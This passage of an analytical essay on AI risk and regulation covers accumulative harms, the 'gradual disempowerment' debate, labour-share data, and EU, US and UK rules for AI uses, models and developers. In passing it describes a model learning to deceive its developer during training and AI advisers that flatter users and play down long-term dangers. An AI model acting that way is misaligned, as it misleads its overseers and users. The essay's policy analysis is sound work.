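Accumulated weakness may not give regulators the kind of warning that the Flash Crash did. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses financial crises to explain why. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another instead of failing, so regulators saw no reason to tighten the rules. The system withstood outside shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point.

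A second illustrative example shows how this can happen. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 points. AI-related harms remove 5 points a year and repairs restore 3, a net loss of 2. After *t* years, its resilience is

100 − 2*t*

A shock that removes 40 points would leave the society with 60 at the start. The same shock would leave it with 2 after 29 years and nothing after 30, even though no single year did much damage. If the society had faced only small shocks of 10 points during those years, and had repaired the damage each time, it would have survived them all, and its members might have concluded that it was as strong as ever.

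The net loss is the difference between two larger numbers, so the fatal date is very sensitive to the rate of repair. Raising repairs from 3 points a year to 4 would postpone it from year 30 to year 60. Raising them to 5 would stop the decline.

Repairs might also increase as the damage becomes obvious, which is essentially Jedlička's objection. Suppose the society adds 0.05 points of repair a year for every point of resilience it has lost. At a loss of 40 points, the extra repair is 2 points a year, enough to cancel the decline, so resilience never falls below 60 and a shock of 40 never becomes fatal. If the society adds only 0.02 points of repair for every point lost, the shock becomes fatal after about 46 years. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people notice the damage and respond strongly enough, which they didn't do in Vredenburgh's example of the banks.

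Efficiency can hide this kind of damage. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, quotes a specialist in food and water security who warns that relying too heavily on any one technique makes farming less resilient, because resilience comes from having a variety of crops and tools. A farm that follows an AI system's advice may produce more every year while its workers forget how to manage without it. Their loss of skill would not show in the harvest figures until the system failed or gave bad advice.

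Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that such a process is too complex to predict, and replies that the complexity makes the hypothesis more realistic and that researchers could use simulations and monitoring to find early warning signs. This is a reasonable research plan, but realism does not make anything easier to measure. Nobody has a numerical scale for society's resilience, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting critical thresholds to later work.

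Vredenburgh suggests a more practical method based on the stress tests that central banks introduced after the financial crisis. Those tests assess whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock. A government could similarly ask a hospital to work for a day without its AI systems. It would not need to know exactly how resilient the hospital is or wait for an accident.

### Central control and distributed monitoring

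Kasirzadeh proposes central control for decisive risk, similar to the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments would monitor the development of advanced AI internationally, impose strict rules on how developers build it, and prepare a coordinated response to emergencies. For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. The two approaches would be combined, with central oversight of the most advanced AI and distributed monitoring of everything else.

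Harm is difficult to control at the source when it comes from useful products. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes this point about AI that displaces workers. People want AI with general abilities, so those abilities are unlikely to be restricted in advance. Most of the effort has to come later, in managing how AI enters society and making sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

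Action against any one product is also hard to justify. In the resilience example, suppose a thousand products share equal responsibility for the net loss of 2 points a year. Banning one of them would postpone the fatal date by about 11 days. As Vredenburgh describes the general problem, a regulator who judges each product separately will probably approve all of them, because each offers real benefits and adds hardly any risk. If the same regulator considered them together, caution might look like the obvious choice. Distributed monitoring would help only if someone had the job of adding up the results.

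Sector regulators could also overlook a model that hospitals and banks share, unless somebody kept a list of the models used in every sector. Even the accumulative risk therefore requires some central oversight. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so regulators would also have to test for this. The tests would take little extra work, because they could use answers that developers already collect for benchmarks.

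The two parts of Kasirzadeh's proposal could also work against each other. Strict control of advanced AI might leave only two or three companies with permission to develop it. That would make it easier to watch for a dangerous superintelligence, but hospitals, banks and power companies would depend on even fewer models. Governments could reduce the danger of that dependence by requiring essential services to be able to work without AI, and by regularly testing whether they can.

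## Gradual loss of human influence

People could lose control of their country even if it kept its hospitals and power grids safe from every AI failure. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to do the work, pay the taxes and pass on the ideas. If AI gradually takes over those roles, they will have less reason to serve people, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. The paper calls the result *disempowerment*, meaning that people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence what happens.

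### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees this. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas gain by supplying it, and because the customer can earn money by doing something useful for others.

People have some deliberate control over these systems, for example through votes, strikes and boycotts. The rest of their influence comes from being needed. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who worked on the paper, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". A government funded by taxes has a reason to educate its workers, and even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order.

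Culture depends on people too. Beliefs spread from person to person, so a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex, though a crusade was also a major cause of their disappearance.

### What AI would change

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI could eventually compete for nearly all mental work, including whatever people moved on to. Duvenaud accepts in principle that there is always some wage at which a person is worth hiring, as many economists would argue, but doubts that firms would bother. Few employers would want to hire 12-year-olds for a dollar an hour, even if it were legal, and adults might come to seem just as unreliable compared with AI. Firms that kept people in charge of important decisions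 would lose business to firms that did not. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make them even less able to compete.

AI could also strengthen existing bad incentives. People who make clickbait often know that it wastes their viewers' time, but they would get fewer views if they made something better. If each of them had a perfectly obedient AI, they would probably use it to make more clickbait.

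A loss of influence in one system can then weaken people's hold on the others. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. A simple model, with made-up numbers, shows how much depends on the strength of these connections. Suppose AI directly costs people 20 points of influence out of 100 in each of the three systems, and each system loses another *c* points for every point lost in each of the other two. The total loss in each system, *L*, is then

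L = 20 + 2cL, so L = 20 / (1 − 2c)

People lose 25 points if *c* is 0.1 and all 100 if it is 0.4. But *c* could be negative, because voters who lose economic power might use the state to get it back. If *c* is −0.25, people lose about 13 points. Nobody has measured *c*, and critics of the paper dispute even whether it is positive.

People might become much richer during this process while their share of control shrank, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In the worst case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford necessities. Unlike Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, which ends in a collapse, this process requires no breakdown and no power-seeking AI, and each step may look like an improvement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise describes people losing control through small decisions that each save time or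 money.

A loss of influence is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as people losing both meaningful influence and any realistic means of regaining it. If the chance of losing influence were 30 percent, and the chance of then being unable to regain it were 20 percent, the chance of permanent disempowerment would be 6 percent. They also point out that people can depend on AI without being disempowered by it.

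### A state that lives on AI profits

A hypothetical democracy collects 100 billion dollars a year, 70 billion from taxes on wages and 30 billion from taxes on company profits. Over twenty years, AI-run firms replace most workers and the economy grows fivefold. The government now collects 500 billion, but only 10 billion comes from wages. It pays every citizen a generous income, and people spend twice as much as before.

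Consumers are richer but have less influence over the economy. If their spending was 70 percent of the economy before, it is now 28 percent. A construction firm that once built flats may earn more by building data centres, because firms that trade with one another now have most of the money.

The state's incentives have also changed. Twenty years ago, a school programme that cost 2 billion dollars a year and raised wages by 5 percent would have brought in 3.5 billion in extra tax. Now it would bring in half a billion, while a policy that raised AI firms' profits by 5 percent would bring in 24.5 billion. A month-long general strike would once have cost the government nearly 6 percent of its annual revenue in wage taxes alone, but would now cost about 0.2 percent. AI systems also do most of the policing. Crime has fallen, but few officers are left who could refuse to break up a protest.

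Meanwhile, people spend much of their free time with AI companions and AI-made entertainment. Duvenaud expects many citizens in such a country to become full-time activists, because politics is their only way to get a higher income. AI firms could pay for a campaign arguing that the citizens' income is a waste of money that could support more deserving digital beings. If voters agreed to freeze the payments, the citizens' share of spending would fall further, and so would their influence over the firms.

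That vote is the least certain step. Until then, citizens can legally reverse everything, and they have a strong reason to do so. Experience with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work, is mixed. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) asserts that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich. Their citizens are often well provided for but have little say in government, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that the strength of a country's institutions before the money arrives matters a great deal.

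### Legal control

The most detailed criticism of the paper is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to their owners. If they do earn wages, competition should push their pay down to roughly the cost of running them, because they are easy to copy, and governments could tax anything left over. People would also keep much of their influence over culture, because they would still be the customers. Davidson expects a few people to gain enormous power, but thinks it about ten times less likely that everyone would be disempowered if AI were *aligned*, meaning that it did what people intended.

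In the comments, reproduced in the GreaterWrong copy of the post, Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how it is spent. Duvenaud gives the related example of English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Another commenter objected that the history of the monarchy looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of influence, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

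Kulveit gives a more general reply in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. When people hear that workers may lose economic power, they say the state will redistribute the money. If they then hear that the state may stop needing its citizens, they say democratic culture will restrain it, and so on. Each answer is reasonable alone, but each relies on a system that AI may be weakening at the same time. Davidson asks in return why the economy, the state and culture, which now serve people reasonably well, would not help each other continue to do so. In the simple model above, this is a disagreement about the sign of *c*.

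Duvenaud admits having no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small share of the wealth. Davidson's objection therefore seems strong against the claim that everyone would lose control, but it gives most people little reassurance. A family with 50,000 dollars in shares would receive 2,500 dollars a year at a 5 percent return, and if it lost the shares, it could not work to replace them. Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI, give everybody money to invest, and let them spend only the returns. At the same rate, an annual income of 30,000 dollars would require 600,000 dollars per person. A much richer economy could afford that, but citizens would have to demand it while the government still needed their support.

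### Advice from AI

If AI is aligned, it should be able to warn people before they lose control. Davidson imagines truthful, superintelligent assistants telling presidents and company heads that their current actions will lead to disaster, and finds it hard to see why the leaders would carry on. Duvenaud calls such advice the biggest reason for hope.

Kulveit replies by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. The most capable systems will probably come from large companies and governments, and will serve the interests of those institutions. A government's AI might be loyal to the state as a whole, in which case officials could end up approving whatever it recommended. An AI loyal to the president personally would be a step towards dictatorship. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let ordinary citizens have AI that could organise a really effective protest against them.

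Citizens might not want the most honest adviser. To make the best case for the other side, Davidson describes a market in which people prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop selling AI that says unwelcome things about where society is heading. Davidson doubts that this pressure would suppress every warning, partly because AI has to be truthful about things people can check. But an assistant could be accurate about those things, such as tax forms, and still play down a danger twenty years away, which people can't yet check.

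Relying on AI could also change the people it was supposed to protect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. Such a team may drive out people who work alone if its work costs less, even if that work reflects its members' values less well. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically models a similar process, in which a person loses control to an AI that only gives advice.

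Davidson also questions whether giving up decisions is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might get them more of what they want. Letting people overrule it could be like letting a 10-year-old make important decisions. This is a serious point, because we don't usually think that following a good doctor's advice is disempowering. But a patient can change doctors, and a society that had handed over its army, courts and economy to AI might find it much harder to take them back.

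### Limits on competition

The pressure to replace people comes from competition, and governments already restrict competition in many ways. Davidson thinks agreement should be fairly easy because few countries and companies lead in AI, and their leaders would deal with one another repeatedly. The change would also be gradual, so people could learn about the problem as it developed and respond better than they could today.

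Kulveit doubts that a few dozen leaders really control the largest states and companies, since the person officially in charge often serves the institution. Leaders can also see a disaster coming and fail to prevent it, as many did before the First World War. Even if everyone would gain from an agreement, they might not settle on how to divide the gains. And if only some countries limited AI, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least influence.

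Duvenaud expects people's influence to fall while better technology makes global agreements easier to enforce, and thinks the outcome depends on which change comes first. If people wait for clear evidence before acting, they might get it only after their votes and strikes have lost most of their power.

Jedlička objects that this paper, like Kasirzadeh's, leaves out people's resistance. A forecast of disempowerment might be enough to provoke resistance, much as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Nobody knows whether resistance would succeed, but it would begin while companies and governments still needed people, which is when it has the best chance.

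### Measuring influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking people's influence in each system. Most of their measures would be informative, but they could also mislead.

| System | Proposed measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes | A manager who approves every AI recommendation may count as the decision-maker |
| Economy | AI's share of national income, separate from labour and capital | Somebody has to decide how much of a firm's profit its AI produced |
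| Culture | Share of popular content that people create | People may create whatever an algorithm rewards |
| Politics | Complexity of new laws | Laws can become more complex without AI |
| Politics | How well voting and other democratic methods change outcomes | AI may have shaped what voters want |

The paper also suggests measuring how well AI can persuade people, how deeply they become attached to it, and how much companies use AI to turn economic power into political power, for example through lobbying.

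Governments already publish one of the paper's economic measures, labour's share of income. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income (the total income from producing goods and services), according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

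Estimates of labor's share of income depend on the measure. Kulveit and colleagues cite a long-run share of around 60 percent, but it comes from a different data series than the 49.6 percent figure, so the gap between them does not show a ten-point fall. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses another method, put the share at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9 percent in early 2000. Statisticians also revise the official income figures, and a revision of less than half a point could bring the 49.6 percent figure back above half.

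Much of the decline in the labor share has nothing to do with current AI. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) explains that the share falls when productivity, prices or both grow faster than wages. The share fell sharply in the 2000s, long before chatbots, and its fall since the pandemic resembles earlier ones. Richard Audoly, who worked on the analysis, told S&P Global (2026) that the share seemed to be falling in all industries. If AI were the main cause, one would expect a much larger fall in the industries that use it most, and probably faster US productivity growth than has occurred.

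Tax rules also affect the measured labour share. Many doctors, lawyers and consultants own the firms they work for, and can report their earnings as profit instead of pay without losing any influence. According to *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economists Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the decline in the corporate labour share since 2000 to this kind of relabelling.

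Workers can earn more even as their share of national income falls. If national income rises from 100 to 120 and pay rises from 50 to 58, workers earn 16 percent more, but their share falls from 50 to about 48 percent. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?*, warns against assuming that a lower share means a transfer of income from labour to capital. Even a real transfer would move money from some people to others, since AI systems do not own company shares.

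Labour's share of income could also stay the same while people lost influence, for example if every company kept its staff on full pay to approve AI decisions they did not understand. It would be more worrying if the share fell fastest where AI did the most work and governments also became less responsive to people who lived on wages.

### The paper's remedies

Kulveit and colleagues recommend requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. They also recommend taxing AI revenue progressively and using the money to support people and subsidise human participation in important sectors. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it prevents.

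Other proposals would strengthen people's influence directly. Democratic decisions could become faster and more representative. AI delegates could argue for each person's interests faster than people can, and regulation could require AI's work in areas such as law and science to be understandable to humans. The paper also calls for research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests, but concedes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for this.

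The tax on AI could make part of the problem worse. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes that governments pass such a tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a government that lives on taxes from AI firms, like the one in the worked example, might protect those firms the way an oil state protects its wells. Davidson's plan to give citizens their own investments would reduce that danger, because people would not need the government to renew their income every year, though they would still need it to enforce their ownership.

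## What to regulate: models, uses or developers

A law that taxes AI or requires people to oversee it has to define what it applies to. *Use-based* rules apply to an activity, such as sorting job applications, whichever model is used. *Model-based* rules apply to every model with a certain property, such as the amount of computing used to train it. *Entity-based* rules apply to an organisation, usually because of its size or its spending on AI, and can cover anything that organisation does.

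Legislators who expect many incremental technologies will probably prefer rules for particular uses, because a tutoring program and a tumour detector can go wrong in very different ways. Those who expect a transformative system will want rules for models or developers, because such a system could do great damage before it had any customers. Most legislators can't be sure which to expect, and the laws they have written so far combine rules for uses, models and developers.

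### Rules for uses

Use-based rules put duties on people close to the harm. A bank can see whom its lending program turns down, and a financial regulator already knows lending law, but the developer of the underlying model may know neither.

This approach suits task-specific AI, meaning a program for one job, such as predicting which borrowers will default. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe four ways in which general-purpose AI is different:

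- It has no single purpose. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen tenants. The stories may be unsuitable for children, the contracts may contain invented facts, and the screening may discriminate. All that these uses have in common is the model's technical properties, such as its size, which reveal little about any of the harms.
- It is harder to test. Evaluators can try a default predictor on past loans whose outcomes they know. A general model has no such obvious target, and it may behave quite differently after a change in its instructions or some extra training.
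- It raises new legal problems, including copyright, defamation and help with making biological weapons. Copyright lawyers and weapons experts have different priorities and tolerate different amounts of risk, so a single AI law is unlikely to suit both.
- Responsibility is spread among more companies. One may train the model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product. The first cannot foresee most of the uses, and a court may be unable to separate one company's contribution from another's.

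Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should usually target uses and their consequences. They would allow technical thresholds only if other rules were impractical, the benefits outweighed the harms, and the danger was severe, plausible and due to the technology itself. They cite European rules on genetically modified crops as a warning. The rules covered one method of altering DNA, so seed producers switched to using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, a method that may be just as risky.

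The first two differences are good reasons to avoid detailed rules for general models. The fourth is also a problem for use-based rules, because the company closest to the harm may be a small one that cannot see how the model learned or correct the model.

Use-based rules can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, examined HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered in early 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that an employer who asked a chatbot to help draft a job advertisement might have had to write both a risk plan and an impact assessment. Some companies would probably have stopped using AI instead, even for harmless purposes.

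### Rules for models

Some dangers depend little on how people use a model. A model might learn to deceive its developer during training, and its customers would be unlikely to notice. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December came from unreleased models, which had no customers. Model-based rules can require tests before release, and one good test can save thousands of customers from having to run their own.

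Such rules usually apply to models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, exceeds a threshold. Regulators can check training compute before a model does any harm. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A later version of the bill added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a "thinking" model that usually does better when it has longer to work on a problem. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Training compute therefore became a worse guide to ability soon after legislators adopted it.

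Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial text for it to learn from. The model exceeds the threshold only if the law counts both. The same question arises for failed training runs, and would arise for a model that kept learning after its release. If states answered it differently, the same model could face strict rules in one state and none in another.

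Instead of setting a compute threshold, a law could name the dangerous abilities it covers. But developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities, and the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about them. Compute thresholds seem most useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look, since a mistake at that stage has relatively minor consequences.

### Rules for developers

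Ball and Ramakrishnan would mainly regulate large AI companies as organisations. They compare AI with drugs and banking. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous if its maker grows careless. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole because its products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside it. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's products, because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep looking for ways around its safeguards.

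One sample law for regulating AI developers would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It could cover dangers that are not properties of any model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems, a foreign government that steals a training method, or a secret decision to abolish an internal safety committee. Companies could also report new AI abilities at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide whether an update was big enough to count as a new model.

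A company might split itself up to stay below the limit, but banking and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one. Regulators would also probably notice, since only five to ten US firms were developing frontier systems in 2025. The more serious objection is that much smaller developers may eventually be able to build very dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, though they recommend heavy investment in making infrastructure more resilient. Their proposal works best while the most dangerous models come from frontier developers.

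### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for uses and models. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. Nine practices are illegal, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, are legal but carry extensive duties. Limited-risk systems mainly have to be transparent, for example by telling people they are talking to a chatbot. The remaining uses have almost no rules.

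Another chapter requires most developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of models with *systemic risk* must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's figure. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Epoch AI's data from May 2026, reports that the number of models above this threshold has doubled since the original compliance guidance was published.

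In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses. The main dates below come from the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) and the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
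| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots |

The EU can therefore already fine the developer of a powerful model, while the duties for CV-sorting software are still a year away. Those duties were delayed partly because the technical standards, which would give companies an accepted way to comply, were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real",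 arguing that they bought time without fixing the excessive demands on high-risk systems.

Some products will have even longer to comply. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could start selling a CV sorter in November 2027 and avoid the duties by not changing its design significantly. If the developer of the underlying model then replaced it with a new version, someone would have to decide whether the CV sorter's design had changed significantly.

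The amendments also strengthened an entity-based part of the law. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, is now usually the sole supervisor of an AI product if the same corporate group makes both the product and the model. It can inspect the group's premises, question staff and demand access to the system. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. If an unrelated company builds the same product on the same model, national authorities usually supervise the product.

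### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the states have legislated first. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature when the comparison appeared in June 2026. All three define frontier models by the 10^26 threshold and place the heaviest duties on large developers, which they identify partly by revenue. These companies must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours under the New York and Illinois legislation. SB 315 would also require independent audits.

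Federal rules for frontier developers are still proposals. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme for developers to share some models with the government before release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would go much further. It also uses the 10^26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning towards it. A developer above the threshold would be "large" if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also face assessments by independent bodies that the government licenses. A supporter quoted by the Office of Congressman Obernolte praised the spending test for sparing smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

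The bill addresses what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a *single incident* that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. Smaller harms would not count, whatever their total. The sponsors' earlier draft from June did not require a single incident. The bill would also let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which could become a problem if better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train.

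*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The narrower June draft in the House would have suspended, for three years, only state laws that specifically regulate the development of models, and left laws about their use in place. But development and use are hard to separate. If a state's chatbot law required companies to train their models differently, a court could reasonably classify it as a law about development or a law about use.

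The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Under the approach its government set out in 2023, existing regulators apply existing law in their own sectors, with shared principles such as safety, fairness and accountability. For example, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices, and the Financial Conduct Authority deals with AI in banks. This works well enough for incremental technologies that stay within one sector, but a frontier model doesn't belong to any single sector. The government's AI Security Institute tests such models, but developers take part voluntarily.

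### A hiring tool built on a frontier model

Suppose a start-up uses a frontier model to rank job applicants, and the tool gives low scores to people who took time off to raise children. Use-based rules handle this problem best, because the start-up and the employer can check the scores of actual applicants. In the EU, the start-up would pay for most of the compliance work. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. At that cost, a thousand start-ups building similar tools on the same model would pay about €24 million to €40 million in total, partly to test the same model repeatedly.

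The start-up might find the bias but be unable to remove it from the model. EU law therefore requires the model's supplier to agree in writing to provide the information and help the start-up needs, and the 2026 amendments added fines for suppliers that break this rule.

A test of the model alone could easily miss the bias, which may depend on the start-up's instructions and the type of job. The US frontier laws would not cover it either, because although they apply to the model's developer, they address catastrophes rather than discrimination.

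Even an audit of every hiring tool could miss the harm that Kim and colleagues simulated, in which employers using the same model all reject the same people. Each tool might treat men and women equally and pass its audit, even though some applicants get no interviews from any employer. To detect this harm, a regulator would have to compare results across employers, which is a task for distributed monitoring.

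### A biological design tool below the threshold

A *biological design tool* is a model that learns from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and proposes new designs. Suppose a university laboratory trains one with 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the US threshold, and it turns out to be good at making viruses more contagious.

The frontier laws would not apply, because the tool used too little computing power. The FRONTIER Act would also exclude it for being too specialised. Entity-based rules would not cover the laboratory, because it spends too little. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, but a criminal planning to make one will not comply with a rule that requires an impact assessment.

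A special threshold for biological models could help. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such a threshold might well satisfy the conditions that Wang and colleagues set for technical rules. But it would burden people who design vaccines, and someone with a more efficient method could stay below it.

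Wang and colleagues also recommend looking at the whole *risk chain*, the series of steps that lead from a model to a harm. One step is getting somebody to make the DNA, so governments could require companies that make DNA to order to check every request, whichever program produced the design. Those companies and their honest customers would pay for the checks, and anybody with their own equipment could avoid them. Still, this seems more promising than trying to find every laboratory that trains a small model.

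A frontier developer might become responsible if its agent operated the tool. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar danger, in which a highly capable agent without secret biological data works with a weaker model that has it. Testing each one separately could understate the danger they pose together. The FRONTIER Act would cover some of these cases because it includes harms to which a frontier model materially contributes.

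### A model that anyone can download

If a company publishes an open-weight frontier model, someone else could remove its safeguards. Model-based rules are most likely to work before publication, while there are no copies to recall. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights would count as a substantial modification if the release called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

The EU exempts open models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Under its new ban on AI-made sexual images, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires developers to respond to reported misuse with measures that are reasonable for their method of release, including open-source release. This standard is realistic, since a company cannot fix copies on other people's computers, but it leaves more of the burden of misuse on the victims.

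Regulators can still enforce use-based rules against a hospital or bank that downloads the model, because they know where to find these institutions. Anonymous users are much harder to reach. Entity-based rules could require the original developer to test the model thoroughly, but would not cover the many small groups that modify it afterwards. A developer in another country might ignore the rules.

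Open models soon catch up with the most advanced ones, so strict rules for frontier companies may delay the spread of a dangerous ability by less than a year. That could still be enough time to repair vulnerable software, but probably not to replace the equipment in every power station.

### Agents from several firms

Suppose a pharmacy's purchasing agent asks a wholesaler's agent about antibiotics. The wholesaler's agent predicts shortages in its reply, and the pharmacy's agent orders ten times the usual amount. A bank's agent sees a valid order and pays. When hundreds of pharmacies' agents do the same, hospitals run out of antibiotics.

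Ordering stock would not normally count as a high-risk use. Each model might pass every test alone, and small models working together could all fall below a compute threshold. Under entity-based rules, each developer could investigate its own agent but would see only part of what happened. The FRONTIER Act excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. With so many agents involved, every developer could argue that its own model's contribution was not material.

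Courts might do no better. Under US product liability law, an injured person can usually sue every company in the chain that sold a faulty product, and the companies can then argue over who pays. But there is no such chain here, because the pharmacy, the wholesaler and the bank did not sell one another their agents. Without good records of the agents' messages, the hospitals and their patients would probably bear the cost.

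A medicine marketplace could instead limit the damage with circuit breakers, like those stock exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash, and pause unusually large orders until a person had checked them. A rule requiring this would apply to the marketplace where the agents trade, rather than to models, uses or developers.

### Combining the targets

A law can give each company the duties it is best able to carry out. For the hiring tool, the model's developer could test for general biases once and share the results, the start-up could test its own product, and the employer could track what happens to actual applicants. This would cost less than making every start-up test the model itself. But the law would have to specify who does what, or each company might assume another had done the checking.

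A rule that combines triggers is easier to get wrong. A company counts as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act only if it meets separate tests for compute, revenue and spending, so failing any one of them keeps it out of the category. A laboratory that spent $5 billion of its investors' money trying to build superintelligence, but had no revenue, would not have to publish a safety framework or pay for the yearly audit. Yet people who expect a transformative system worry about exactly this kind of developer.

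If passing any one test were enough, the law would cover that laboratory but also some harmless projects. Wang and colleagues warn that a compute threshold could include climate models. The best compromise may be to treat light and burdensome duties differently. The law could require any developer that passed one test to tell the government what it was training and how it protected the results. Officials could then decide which developers needed audits, including a laboratory with no revenue. Climate scientists would have to fill in a form, which seems a small burden if it lets the government know who is building the most powerful systems.

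## When to intervene under uncertainty

Legislators who know what a law should cover still have to decide when to pass it, and technology often changes faster than the law can. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, illustrate this *pacing problem* with the $100 million minimum training cost in California's vetoed SB 1047. The legislature passed the bill in the summer of 2024. By January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the governor had signed SB 1047, California would have needed a new bill to lower the threshold.

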